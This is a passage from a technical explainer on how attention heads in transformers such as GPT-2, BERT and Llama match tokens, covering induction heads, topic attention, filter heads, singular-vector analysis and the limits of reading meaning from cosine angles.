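The raising share has a correlation of 0.96 with whether tokens score highest with themselves when their embedding vectors go through the matrix. The heads that come closest to comparing similarity therefore tend to be those that find repeated words. This is a much weaker ability than finding synonyms, because a head can recognise a second *bread* without giving *toast* a high score.

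Heads of the kind in the last row are called induction heads, and Li had predicted that they would be one-way. In *fresh bread and fresh*, an induction head at the second *fresh* attends to *bread*. An earlier head has added information to the vector at *bread* showing that the previous word was *fresh*, and the induction head matches the second *fresh* with that information. The match does not depend on the angle between the embedding vectors of *fresh* and *bread*.

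Li then removed one part of the matrix from each head in turn. Removing the symmetric parts raised GPT-2's prediction loss by a total of 2.60, compared with 0.39 for the antisymmetric parts. But removing the antisymmetric part from a single induction head raised the loss on repeated text from 0.21 to 1.77. So GPT-2's predictions depend mostly on two-way matching, although a few heads depend on one-way matching.

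### Words that share a topic

The matrices show what heads could do with similar words, but not how much attention related words receive in real text. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) provides early evidence, mostly from encoders. It begins with an artificial language in which every word belongs to one topic. Each document mixes words from a few topics in random order, and a one-layer transformer learns to fill in masked words.

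The paper's first theorem assumes that attention is uniform and that only the embedding vectors are trained. In the best solution, a word's dot products with all the words of its own topic add up to more than its dot products with the words of any other topic. With the masking rates used in the experiments, the difference is 1.16. But the sum for a word's own topic includes its dot product with itself, so the theorem also allows a solution in which each word resembles only itself. The paper mentions this as a special case.

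In the second theorem, every word has a fixed vector perpendicular to all the others, and training changes the value matrix, which determines what an attended word contributes to the prediction. After training, each visible word contributes more to predictions of words from its own topic than to predictions of words from other topics. The third theorem uses this value matrix and describes the best attention weights when the number of topics is very large. On average, a token should give more attention to words from its own topic than to words from other topics. The average for its own topic includes copies of the same word as well as different words.

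In the third theorem, different words are always at 90 degrees, so their angles can't explain the attention between them. The query-key matrix has to learn which words should attend to each other, as with *bake* and *bread*.

The models trained on artificial text learned two different solutions. Here are their average attention weights:

| What the value matrix learned | Same word | Other words of the topic | Words of other topics |
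|---|---|---|---|
| Each word predicts its whole topic | 0.0081 | 0.0100 | 0.0071 |
| Each word predicts mainly itself | 0.0918 | 0.0018 | 0.0026 |

In the second solution, words attend less to other words in their own topic than to words in other topics. The topics in the training text alone therefore don't determine whether related words attend to each other.

To test released models, Li and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the words of Wikipedia into 100 topics, then removed function words and kept only the most typical words of each topic. They divided the average attention weight between words from the same topic by the average between words from different topics. They also corrected for text length, because tokens in short texts have larger attention weights on average and fewer topics to attend to. Without this correction, even an untrained model seems to give more attention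 to words of the same topic.

| Model | Ratio of cosines | Ratio of attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| BERT, untrained | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In every trained model, words from the same topic had higher cosines and more attention than words from different topics. However, the ratios of same-topic to different-topic cosines are not comparable between models with different baselines, because dividing by a baseline close to zero produces a large ratio from a small difference. BERT's ratio was 1.21 and its same-topic pairs had an average cosine of 0.468, so its different-topic pairs averaged about 0.39, a difference of 0.08. RoBERTa's ratio was 6.44. If its different-topic pairs have a cosine of 0.02, the baseline Luisto found for random pairs in RoBERTa-base, its same-topic pairs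 have a cosine of about 0.13, and the difference is 0.11, not much larger than BERT's.

BERT sometimes gave more attention to words of the same topic even though their cosines were no higher. When Li and colleagues let words belong to several topics and included less typical words, BERT's cosine ratio fell to 0.97 and 0.99 in two tests, while its attention ratios were 1.17 and 1.13.

Li and colleagues found a clearer difference when they compared the 105 pairs of words that occurred together most often in BERT's Wikipedia sample with 105 pairs from one topic.

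| Pairs | Average cosine | Average attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 0.468 | 0.00659 |
| Most often together | 0.316 | 0.00751 |

The pairs that often occur together had lower cosines but 14% more attention, and the result was similar with 435 and 1,711 pairs. If cosine alone determined attention, the pairs with higher cosines would have received more of it. Distance could explain part of the difference, because words that often occur together may be closer to each other in a sentence, and the comparison doesn't control for that. Both kinds of pairs also seem to receive less attention than an average pair of tokens, since the length correction sets that average at 0.01.

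### When attention makes words similar

Cosine and attention can also be correlated because attention makes vectors more similar by mixing them together. Suppose the head in the example adds the vectors it attends to without changing them, and only *bread* and *bake* are visible. *Bake* gives *bread* 98% of its attention, so its vector changes from (0, 1) to about (0.98, 1.02), and its angle to *bread* falls from 90 degrees to 46. The measurement has to use the vectors that enter the layer, because measuring the angle afterward could wrongly suggest that similar words attend to each other.

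Geshkovski and colleagues studied this feedback mathematically in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*. They treat tokens as points on a sphere and set the query, key and value matrices to the identity. Similar tokens then attend to each other most, which pulls them closer and increases their attention further. The tokens first gather into several clusters, and with unlimited layers the clusters merge into a single point. The theory tracks the process with a quantity called the energy:

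E = (1 / 2βn²) × the sum of exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) over all pairs of tokens

Here n is the number of tokens and β controls how strongly attention favours the highest scores. With two tokens and β = 1, the energy is 0.93 when their vectors are perpendicular and 1.36 when they point the same way. In the theory, the energy never falls from one layer to the next.

*Part 1* (2026), a blog post subtitled *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, tests these predictions on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT, an encoder that applies the same layer repeatedly. It reports that, on nine texts of up to about 500 tokens, the energy rose overall in every trained model but fell at one or more layers for every text and every β. The energy can fall only if some tokens move apart, which can't happen if attention only pulls similar tokens together.

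Training also prevented much of the merging. In untrained GPT-2 large, about 75% of token pairs reached a cosine above 0.9, compared with 1% to 16% in the trained large and XL models. In trained GPT-2 small, however, 87% to 97% did. These cosines are not centred, so they may partly reflect a high baseline rather than clusters.

The falls in energy show that the idealised theory doesn't describe trained models, but the query-key matrix may not be what causes them. Real layers also have feed-forward networks and value matrices, and either can push tokens apart. Energy also fell on most texts in untrained GPT-2 large, so the falls don't require learned structure.

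*Part 1* also tests whether attention follows the clusters. It uses a measure that is close to 0 when tokens split into groups that hardly attend to one another. In BERT and ALBERT, layers with more clusters tended to have more divided attention. This correlation uses only the number of clusters, so it doesn't show whether tokens in the same cluster also attend to each other. ALBERT gives somewhat better evidence that the division is learned, because only its trained version had heads with divided attention.

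GPT-2's attention looked divided in every head, but so did the untrained model's. This happened because tokens can't attend to later ones, which makes the measure close to 0 whatever the text. The post therefore draws no conclusion about GPT-2, and anyone using a similar measure on a decoder needs the same untrained control.

### Position and the first token

Two words can also attend to each other because of where they are. With GPT-2's position vectors p and q added to the word vectors x and y, the score in the first layer, leaving out normalisation, has four terms:

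(x + p)ᵀ M (y + q) = xᵀMy + xᵀMq + pᵀMy + pᵀMq

Only the first term compares the two words. The last term depends only on position, so it can make neighbouring words attend to each other whatever they mean. Li's *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* suggests that GPT-2's strongest previous-token heads work by matching the vectors of neighbouring positions. A nearly symmetric matrix may therefore be comparing positions rather than words.

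Llama models instead rotate pairs of entries in the query and key by an amount that depends on position. In the fastest pair, each position adds one radian, or about 57 degrees. If a query and key match perfectly in this pair, the pair contributes 1 to the score at a distance of zero, 0.54 one token apart and −0.99 three tokens apart. The slowest pairs hardly turn. The score for the same two words therefore changes with distance, so the symmetry score of M in a Llama model applies only at zero distance.

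Some tokens also attract attention from almost all the others. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) found that in BERT's first layers, the marker at the start of the text usually received the most attention. In the middle layers, attention went mostly to nearby tokens, and in the last layers, to full stops and commas. In decoders, the first token often attracts attention in a similar way.

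Halevi and colleagues also took dot products between a head's output vectors at different positions. One head in BERT's last layer produced similar outputs for two copies of *airport* that were 108 tokens apart. The copies didn't necessarily attend to each other, because both could have attended to the same full stop, which would also make their outputs similar. This is plausible in a layer where punctuation gets most of the attention.

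A token that attracts most of the attention makes every other weight small. Suppose that with *toast* as the query, a head gives the first token a score of 6, *bread* 2 and eight other words 0 each. The first token gets 96% of the attention and *bread* gets 1.8%. Without the first token, *bread* would get 48%. But in both cases, *bread* gets 7.4 times as much as each of the other eight words. The ratio of two weights from the same query depends only on the difference between their scores, so the ratio is a better measure of preference than the weights themselves.

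Ratios can also help to separate similarity from position. Consider *she put the bread by the chair and made toast* and the same sentence with *bread* and *chair* swapped. Suppose a decoder head at *toast* has these invented attention weights:

| Order | *bread* | *chair* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bread* first | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 |
| *chair* first | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

If word and position have separate effects, *bread* has an advantage of √(3 × 0.75) = 1.5 over *chair*, and the first place √(3 / 0.75) = 2 over the second. Testing only the first order would put the advantage of *bread* at 3. But the two effects can interact, especially in Llama models, so the test needs many sentences and several distances.

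To test similarity in general, a researcher would repeat this with many sets of three words and check whether the advantage grows with the centred cosine between the vectors entering the layer. The researcher has to test each head separately, because if one head attends more to similar words and another attends less, the two effects could cancel in an average. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a few will seem to attend more to similar words by chance. The researcher should confirm those heads on new words before intervening on the directions they match.

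## Finding the directions that attention matches

An attention head may give *pear* more attention when its vector is at a smaller angle to that of another fruit word attending to it, without using the fact that both words name fruit. Words for fruit usually also share a part of speech and a topic and have similar frequencies, and the head could be comparing any of these. Similarly, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces how researchers learned from 2019 on that a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering much to the prediction.

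A stronger test changes the model while it runs:

1. Find the few directions, or subspace, in which the head compares two words.
2. Change a word's position in that subspace and leave the rest of its vector alone.
3. Check whether attention moves, and whether it moves less after a similar change in other directions.

### Filter heads

Some of the clearest evidence that heads can attend by category comes from experiments with lists. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list of objects followed by a task, such as finding the fruit. At the colon after *Answer*, certain heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call filter heads, attended mainly to the fruit.

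They then took these heads' query vectors from a prompt with a request for a fruit and put them into a prompt with a different list and a request for a vehicle. In 86% of tests, the model ranked the fruit in the new list above every other item. The researchers had selected the heads using only requests for kinds of objects, but the heads also worked for some other requests.

| Request | Tests in which the model followed the inserted query |
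|---|---|
| Kind of object | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhyme | 4% |

These heads evidently don't compare sounds, though others might. In 65% of tests, adding the query vectors for two categories, such as fruit and vehicle, made the model search for either one.

To test what the keys contain, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted the query for *fruit* and swapped the key vectors of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 tests (78%). So the query contains the requested category, which the model compares with the item's identity in the key.

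The model also needs these heads. When the researchers stopped 79 of them, fewer than 2% of the model's heads, from attending to anything but the start marker, accuracy on prompts the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 22.5%. Blocking 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. Blocking the heads they had found for counting the items in a category barely reduced accuracy on that task, so the model must have another way to count.

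Changing one filter head often had little effect on the answer, because other heads compensated. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly found that the components behind an attention behaviour usually span several heads. Finding no effect from changing a single head is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a similarity.

The token that attends here is a colon, whose vector contains information about the request from earlier words. *Apple* and *pear* are similar for this head because both match a request for fruit, but *apple* doesn't attend to *pear*. Measuring the angle between the two words and looking for attention between them would therefore miss the effect.

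It also matters whether the request comes before or after the list. When it came first, inserting a new query had almost no effect. If the request is for fruit, a decoder can mark each matching item as it processes the list, and later only has to find the mark. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by placing the mark on a wrong item, and the model selected that item.

### Matched and unmatched pairs

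Replacing a whole query or key changes everything in it, including anything unrelated to category. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, isolate the part that matters with a method that needs no training:

1. For each query, take a key that matches it in the property of interest and one that doesn't. The two keys should be alike in everything else.
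2. Multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a square matrix. Average these matrices over the matched pairs, and separately over the unmatched pairs.
3. Subtract the unmatched average from the matched one. Whatever the two kinds of pair have in common cancels out.
4. Split the difference into terms that each pair one direction among the queries with one direction among the keys. These directions are the singular vectors, and the size of each term is its singular value. Keep the fewest terms that account for 99% of the sum of the squared entries.

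The averages are covariances in a loose sense, since the method doesn't subtract the mean vectors first.

An invented example with two-entry vectors can be worked out by hand. The first entry depends on an item's category (fruit or vehicle), and the second depends on something else, such as the item's place in the list.

| Query | Matched key | Unmatched key |
|---|---|---|
| fruit (2, 1) | *apple* (1, 3) | *car* (−1, 3) |
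| vehicle (−2, 1) | *bus* (−1, −1) | *pear* (1, −1) |

For the fruit query and *apple*, the products are 2 × 1 and 2 × 3 in the top row and 1 × 1 and 1 × 3 in the bottom row. The other pairs work the same way.

| Pair | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| fruit, *apple* | 2, 6 | 1, 3 |
| vehicle, *bus* | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| **Matched average** | 2, 4 | 0, 1 |
| fruit, *car* | −2, 6 | −1, 3 |
| vehicle, *pear* | −2, 2 | 1, −1 |
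| **Unmatched average** | −2, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **Difference** | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

One term is left, with a singular value of 4. It pairs the first entry of the query with the first entry of the key. The second entry does not appear in it, even though it is the larger one in *apple*.

Swapping the first entries of *apple* and *car* reverses their scores with the fruit query, so *apple* drops from 5 to 1 and *car* rises from 1 to 5. If the head attends only to these two words, and we leave out the division by √n, *apple*'s share of the attention falls from 98% to 2%.

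This head treats *apple* and *pear* as the same kind of thing, even though the whole key for *apple* is 117 degrees from the key for *pear* and only 37 degrees from the key for *car*.

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on small attention heads that they trained on artificial data with two known properties. It recovered the right number of directions for each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. Swapping both sets of directions moved all the attention. With too few dimensions, the head represented the two properties in shared directions, and the method no longer recovered them properly. The method also finds only the properties that a researcher thinks to build pairs for.

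### Five categories in Llama and Qwen

Lee and colleagues then looked for filter heads in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. They wrote 2,000 prompts, each with a list of items from several categories followed by the name of one category, and kept the three heads whose attention most favoured items in the requested category. They took the query from the last token, the matched keys from items in the requested category, and the unmatched keys from all other items.

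For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), the method returned a single direction. This is partly expected, because every query in the fruit calculation is a query for fruit. If those queries were identical, the difference between the two averages would be that one query multiplied by the gap between the average fruit key and the average other key, which always gives one direction. The result identifies a direction that separates fruits from other items, but it can't show that they differ in only one way.

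Within the five-dimensional subspace, queries and keys of the same category lined up, apart from a shift that separated all queries from all keys. When the researchers extended the analysis to 13 categories, the keys of related categories were close together: animals and birds, countries and cities, male and female names. The method looks for directions that separate the categories, so some separation is built in. But it uses no information about which categories are related, so the closeness of related categories comes from the model.

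Lee and colleagues got better evidence by swapping parts of keys between items. In 1,000 new samples, each with five categories, they took one key from the requested category and one from another, and swapped the parts that lie in the five-dimensional subspace. Much of the attention moved to the other item, far more than when they swapped the keys' parts in five random directions. Not all of it moved, so the heads also respond to something outside the subspace.

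Random directions are a weak control. A key in Llama 3.1 8B has 128 entries, so five random directions contain on average only about 4% of the squared difference between two keys. The five directions in which keys vary most would be a stronger control. The experiment also measured only attention, not the model's answers, though Sen Sharma and colleagues had already shown that changing filter heads can change the answer.

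The same method can separate a word's identity from its position. In one task, a model reads nine statements such as *the jam is in Box Z* and a question about one object. An attention head can find the box by the object's name or by the object's place in the order of statements. In Lee and colleagues' tests, order usually took up two or three directions and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

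Similarity in category can affect where particular heads attend through only a few directions, and the angle between whole vectors may not show it. A property that makes up a few percent of each vector, such as being a noun or a verb, hardly changes the angle between two words, but a head that uses only the directions encoding that property could still separate the categories easily.

### Directions from the matrix alone

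The contrastive method needs labelled categories. A researcher without any can split the query-key matrix M itself into singular vectors, which turns the score into a sum:

score = σ₁(x · u₁)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(x · u₂)(v₂ · y) + …

Here x is the vector of the attending word and y is the vector of the other word. Each term is the product of the singular value σ, the component of x along a left singular vector u, and the component of y along a right singular vector v. The head that linked *bake* with *bread* had a single term, with σ = 4, u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0).

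Singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another, and they don't necessarily correspond to meaningful features, such as being a fruit. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when singular vectors do match features. They trained a small model whose tokens were sums of known features. Its attention head had to attend when the attending token contained one particular feature and the attended token contained another. After training, the head's top pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features.

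They proved that the match is exact for such a head if the features are spread evenly over all directions. Otherwise the singular vector tilts away from the feature. Suppose the attending tokens have only two features, with a cosine of 0.6 between them, and the head should respond to just one. By the theorem, the singular vector is perpendicular to the unwanted feature, which leaves it 37 degrees from the wanted one. Features in real models are spread unevenly, but in simulations with about as much unevenness as GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

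No one knows a real model's true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few terms of the sum could explain why a head attends to one token more than the others, as they should if singular vectors match features. They used sentences like *Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to*, where the correct next word is *Mary*. In the Pythia-160M heads known to take part in this task, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the total, and the number of terms was mostly small in GPT-2 too.

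That count can understate how many terms matter, because it ignores terms that cancel. If the terms are 3, 3, −1 and −2, the total is 3 and a single term reaches it, though all four matter. A second measure, based on the terms' absolute sizes, also showed increasing concentration as Pythia trained. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed the effect, so it doesn't come only from a few large singular values.

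The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. This makes it harder to conclude, as *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) does, that a few matching directions dominate a head when it has a few large singular values. That conclusion may hold on average over many texts but still identify the wrong directions for a particular sentence.

Directions found in the weights still need to be tested by intervening on a running model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) used the weights of Gemma and Llama models to pick out autoencoder features that should attract attention from a particular head, then removed those features from running models. Its controls were other features of matching size, which make a better comparison than random directions. Removing a selected feature typically changed the average attention from later tokens to that feature's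 position by about 0.001, compared with about 0.00001 for most controls. Both changes are small because they are averaged over dozens of later tokens, but disturbing the vector in general would not easily explain a hundredfold difference.

### Word matching in search models

Some heads come close to comparing words by similarity. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026), Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues studied three BERT-based models that take a search query and a passage together and predict whether the passage is relevant. They looked for heads where attention between query words and passage words is stronger when the passage is relevant than when it is a random one.

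Each model had such heads. In early and middle layers they mostly linked copies of the same word, and in later layers they linked different words. The researchers call links between different words semantic matching, but they count any two different tokens as semantic, so a link between *bake* and *baking* would qualify.

To explain the matching, Vast and colleagues measured how well each head's left and right singular vectors align with each other, which is separate from whether either one aligns with a feature. They multiplied each singular value by the dot product of its two vectors and summed the results. For the head that links *bake* with *bread*, the two vectors are perpendicular, so the sum is 0. If both vectors were (1, 0), the sum would be 4, and *bread* would score highest with itself.

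The sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M. Dividing it by the model's dimension gives the average score of a random vector of length 1 with itself. When this average is high, tokens tend to score well with tokens like themselves, so a small angle tends to raise attention.

The important matching heads tended to have high values. They also tended to favour links between the search and the passage over links within the passage, which a head must do to find a search word in the passage rather than a nearby repeat of the same word. Several matching heads lacked this combination, and Vast and colleagues say that their explanation needs more work. The exceptions may arise because the sum counts every direction equally, including those that real words hardly use. A head could compare words by similarity in the few directions that matter and still have a sum near zero.

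### Where a head looks and what it passes on

The query-key matrix determines only which tokens a head attends to, while the value and output matrices determine what it adds to the residual stream. In *The capital of France is*, a head can attend to *France* and add a vector that raises the score of *Paris*. This doesn't require a small angle between *France* and *Paris*, or any attention between them.

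In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) scored attention heads by what they pass on. To test a head for the country–capital relation, they multiplied the embedding vector of each country, such as *France*, by the head's value and output matrices and compared the result with every unembedding vector. The pair counted as a match if the capital, *Paris*, was among the top 10 tokens (25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies). The head's relation score was the share of pairs that matched, and they counted a head as implementing the relation if it scored at least 15%.

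They scored heads this way for 20 relations in six models and compared the scores with the heads' outputs on real prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.85 for capitals, 0.86 for opposites and 0.69 for synonyms. So a head's weights can indicate whether it tends to turn a word into its opposite, which you can't learn from the angle between *hot* and *cold*.

In Pythia 12B, removing the highest-scoring heads for capitals lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%, and accuracy on control tasks was unaffected. The method can remove up to 150 heads in that model, so the ability may be spread over many heads. The relation score leaves out the query-key matrix, so it can't show when a head will attend to *France*.

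Later methods study both where a head attends and what it passes on. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) measures what each head adds to the residual stream on a given prompt, which depends on both its attention weights and its values. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses the model's weights to analyse both where a head attends and what it passes on. One head it describes attends from the second *John* in a sentence to the first and passes on a signal that the name is a duplicate. A head that matches identical words may therefore pass on something other than the word's meaning.

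Keys and values can also differ in how much they respond to the same change. *PRISM-Δ* (2026), which uses a method related to the contrastive one to make models focus on chosen parts of a prompt, compared how far keys and values shifted in each head. The two shifts had a correlation of only 0.34. Keys shifted most in middle layers, and values in late layers.

Removing an attention head removes both its attention pattern and the information it moves between tokens, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing either. To test whether similarity directs attention, a researcher should change the keys or queries and leave the values as they are.

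## Judging what an angle can say about meaning

As Wang's example of doubling and halving entries showed, a model's predictions don't determine the angles between its token vectors. Two models could make identical predictions even though *bread* and *toast* are 90 degrees apart in one and 11 degrees in the other. This is the most basic objection to reading meaning from angles, and how serious it is depends on where in the model the vectors come from.

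### The same predictions at different angles

Suppose the unembedding vectors of two words are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the model's final vector is (3, 2). Suppose we then divide the second entry of every unembedding vector by 10 and multiply the second entry of every final vector by 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First word | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Second word | (1, −1) | (1, −0.1) |
| Final vector | (3, 2) | (3, 20) |
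| Scores | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| Angle between the words | 90° | 11° |

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that multiplying the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix leaves every score unchanged, provided the final vectors are multiplied by the inverse of that matrix's transpose. Training responds only to the model's word probabilities, so it doesn't single out one inner product, the rule that determines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues see no obvious reason why the ordinary inner product should reflect meaning.

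Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that cosines in simple recommendation models can depend on the penalty that keeps the numbers small during training. These models give each user and each item a vector, and use the dot product of the two to predict whether the user will choose the item. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item tables, stretching an axis in one table and shrinking it by the same factor in the other changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items 0, as if no item resembled any other. If the penalty applies to each table separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change the cosines.

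Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Rescaling the same trained model in three ways gave very different results for which items were alike.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of a neural network's weights, resembles the separate penalty, so it may lead training to one particular set of angles, though for reasons unrelated to meaning. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, but they tested only linear models.

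### An inner product based on the vocabulary

Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product by a rule about meaning. Language and gender can vary independently, as in *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*, so the directions for these two concepts should be perpendicular. They call an inner product with this property causal. To find one, they assume that knowing whether a random word from the vocabulary is French says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leaves a whole family of inner products, from which they pick a simple member without claiming a principle for the choice:

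⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

Here C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The formula is equivalent to whitening the vectors (rescaling them so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions) and then taking an ordinary dot product.

Suppose the vocabulary in the first example consists of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both entries have a variance of 1, so the causal inner product is the ordinary one. Shrinking the second entry reduces its variance to 0.01, so the formula multiplies its contribution by 100. The inner product of the two words is then 1 × 1 + 100 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0, and they are perpendicular again. The same cancellation happens for any invertible matrix.

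Park and colleagues tested the idea on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, each defined by 4 to 63 pairs of words, such as *actor* and *actress*. A concept's direction was the average difference between the words in its pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, a pair left out of the average aligned with that direction much better than random pairs did. Most concepts' directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, while those of related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts, had higher inner products.

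Ordinary cosines also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. The main exception was the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which had high cosines with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, ordinary cosines did not reflect the concepts, but the causal inner product still did. The researchers suggest that Gemma's tied embeddings may be the reason.

The method needs pairs of single tokens that differ in one respect. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept like truthfulness has no such pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by Park and others, extends the approach to categories without natural opposites, such as animals, and tests it on more than 900 concepts.

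*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the perpendicular directions in the follow-up are trivial in high-dimensional spaces. A version posted on the forum LessWrong reports the same geometry in whitened random vectors from an untrained model. This also weakens the case for treating causal inner products near zero as a sign that two languages are separable, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does.

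Some of the higher values among verb concepts also result from how the differences are defined. The differences *accepts* − *accept* and *accepted* − *accept* both subtract the vector for *accept*, so their cosine would be about 0.5 even if all three vectors were random. The left-out pairs are better evidence, because with random vectors their differences would not align with the average difference for pairs of other words.

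*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept's direction from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening before aligning the languages beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases. Whitening that assigned the same variances to random directions beat it in 51.0%. The real directions therefore gave no advantage over random ones, but whitening of either kind also gave none over plain alignment. The test measured success by ordinary cosine, so it does not settle whether causal angles reflect meaning within one language.

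The same study shows that the choice of inner product can affect grammar and meaning differently. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech using either the 10% of directions in which unembedding vectors vary most or the 10% in which they vary least. In six of eight models, the high-variance directions gave better accuracy, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Whitening gives these directions less weight, so it may slightly reduce how much grammar contributes to an angle. In the other two models, both Qwen 2.5, the low-variance directions gave better accuracy.

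### What normalisation rules out

The first example left out the normalisation that a transformer applies before it scores words. Llama's version rescales every vector to a length of √d, which is √2 here. The final vector (3, 2) becomes (1.18, 0.78), and the two words score 1.96 and 0.39. The stretched vector (3, 20) becomes (0.21, 1.40), and with the shrunken word vectors the scores are 0.35 and 0.07. If these were the only two words, the probability of the first would drop from 83% to 57%. No fixed correction could work for every text, because the stretch doesn't change a final vector of (3, 0).

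Rotating the whole residual stream, however, preserves lengths, so the model computes the same thing if every part that reads from or writes to the stream rotates to match. The rotation also preserves angles. Linear transformations other than rotations, reflections and uniform scaling generally change what normalisation does, so the freedom that Park and colleagues describe doesn't extend to residual vectors in a Llama model, or to the embedding vectors that start the stream.

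GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average entry from each vector, so adding the same number to every entry can change the angle between two vectors without changing their normalised versions. For example, (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1) are 120 degrees apart, but adding 3 to every entry gives (5, 2, 2) and (2, 5, 2), which are only 43 degrees apart. Subtracting each vector's average entry before measuring angles avoids this problem.

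The final normalisation multiplies each entry by a learned scale, so the angles between unembedding vectors can still change without affecting the model's scores. For example, a model could make one scale ten times larger and the matching entry of every unembedding vector ten times smaller. This could turn (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90 degrees apart, into (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which are about 11 degrees apart. Multiplying each unembedding entry by its learned scale before measuring the angle undoes this change. With tied embeddings, the same vectors also enter the residual stream, so the unscaled angle compares words as inputs and the scaled angle compares them as predictions.

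### Angles between keys

The objection applies fully inside an attention head. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that applying an invertible change to a head's queries and the inverse change to its keys leaves every attention score the same.

In the earlier example of a head that matches categories, the keys were (1, 3) for *apple*, (1, −1) for *pear* and (−1, 3) for *car*. *Apple* was 117 degrees from *pear* and 37 degrees from *car*. Dividing the second entry of every key by ten and multiplying the second entry of every query by ten leaves the head's attention unchanged, but *apple* is then 22 degrees from *pear* and 147 degrees from *car*.

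Llama rotates queries and keys by position. This limits how they can be changed without affecting the model's output, but each rotating pair of entries can still have its own scale. Yao and colleagues use KeyDiff as a practical example. It saves memory by discarding tokens according to the cosines between their keys, so two models that compute the same function could discard different tokens. KeyDiff may still work well, but the cosines can't explain why.

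Yao and colleagues suggest measuring how much a head's scores would change, on average, if one key replaced another:

distance² = average of (q · k₁ − q · k₂)² over real queries q

*Pear* and *car* are both at distance 4 from *apple* when measured with the two queries from the earlier example, (2, 1) for fruit and (−2, 1) for vehicles. The distances are the same before and after the rescaling, so by this measure neither word is a better substitute for *apple*, regardless of the angles.

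### One angle, several reasons

Even a well-defined angle can be small for different reasons. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, split the cosine into a sum over separate axes. They find the axes with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary as independently as possible, and many of these turn out to have a recognisable meaning. Here is an invented example:

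| Axis | *bread* and *toast* | *bread* and *table* |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Household object | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Noun | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Word frequency | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| **Cosine** | **0.30** | **0.30** |

The separate rows distinguish the two pairs, but the total doesn't. However, independent component analysis normally gives every axis the same variance, so the total is the cosine of the rescaled vectors, which may differ from the cosine of the original vectors.

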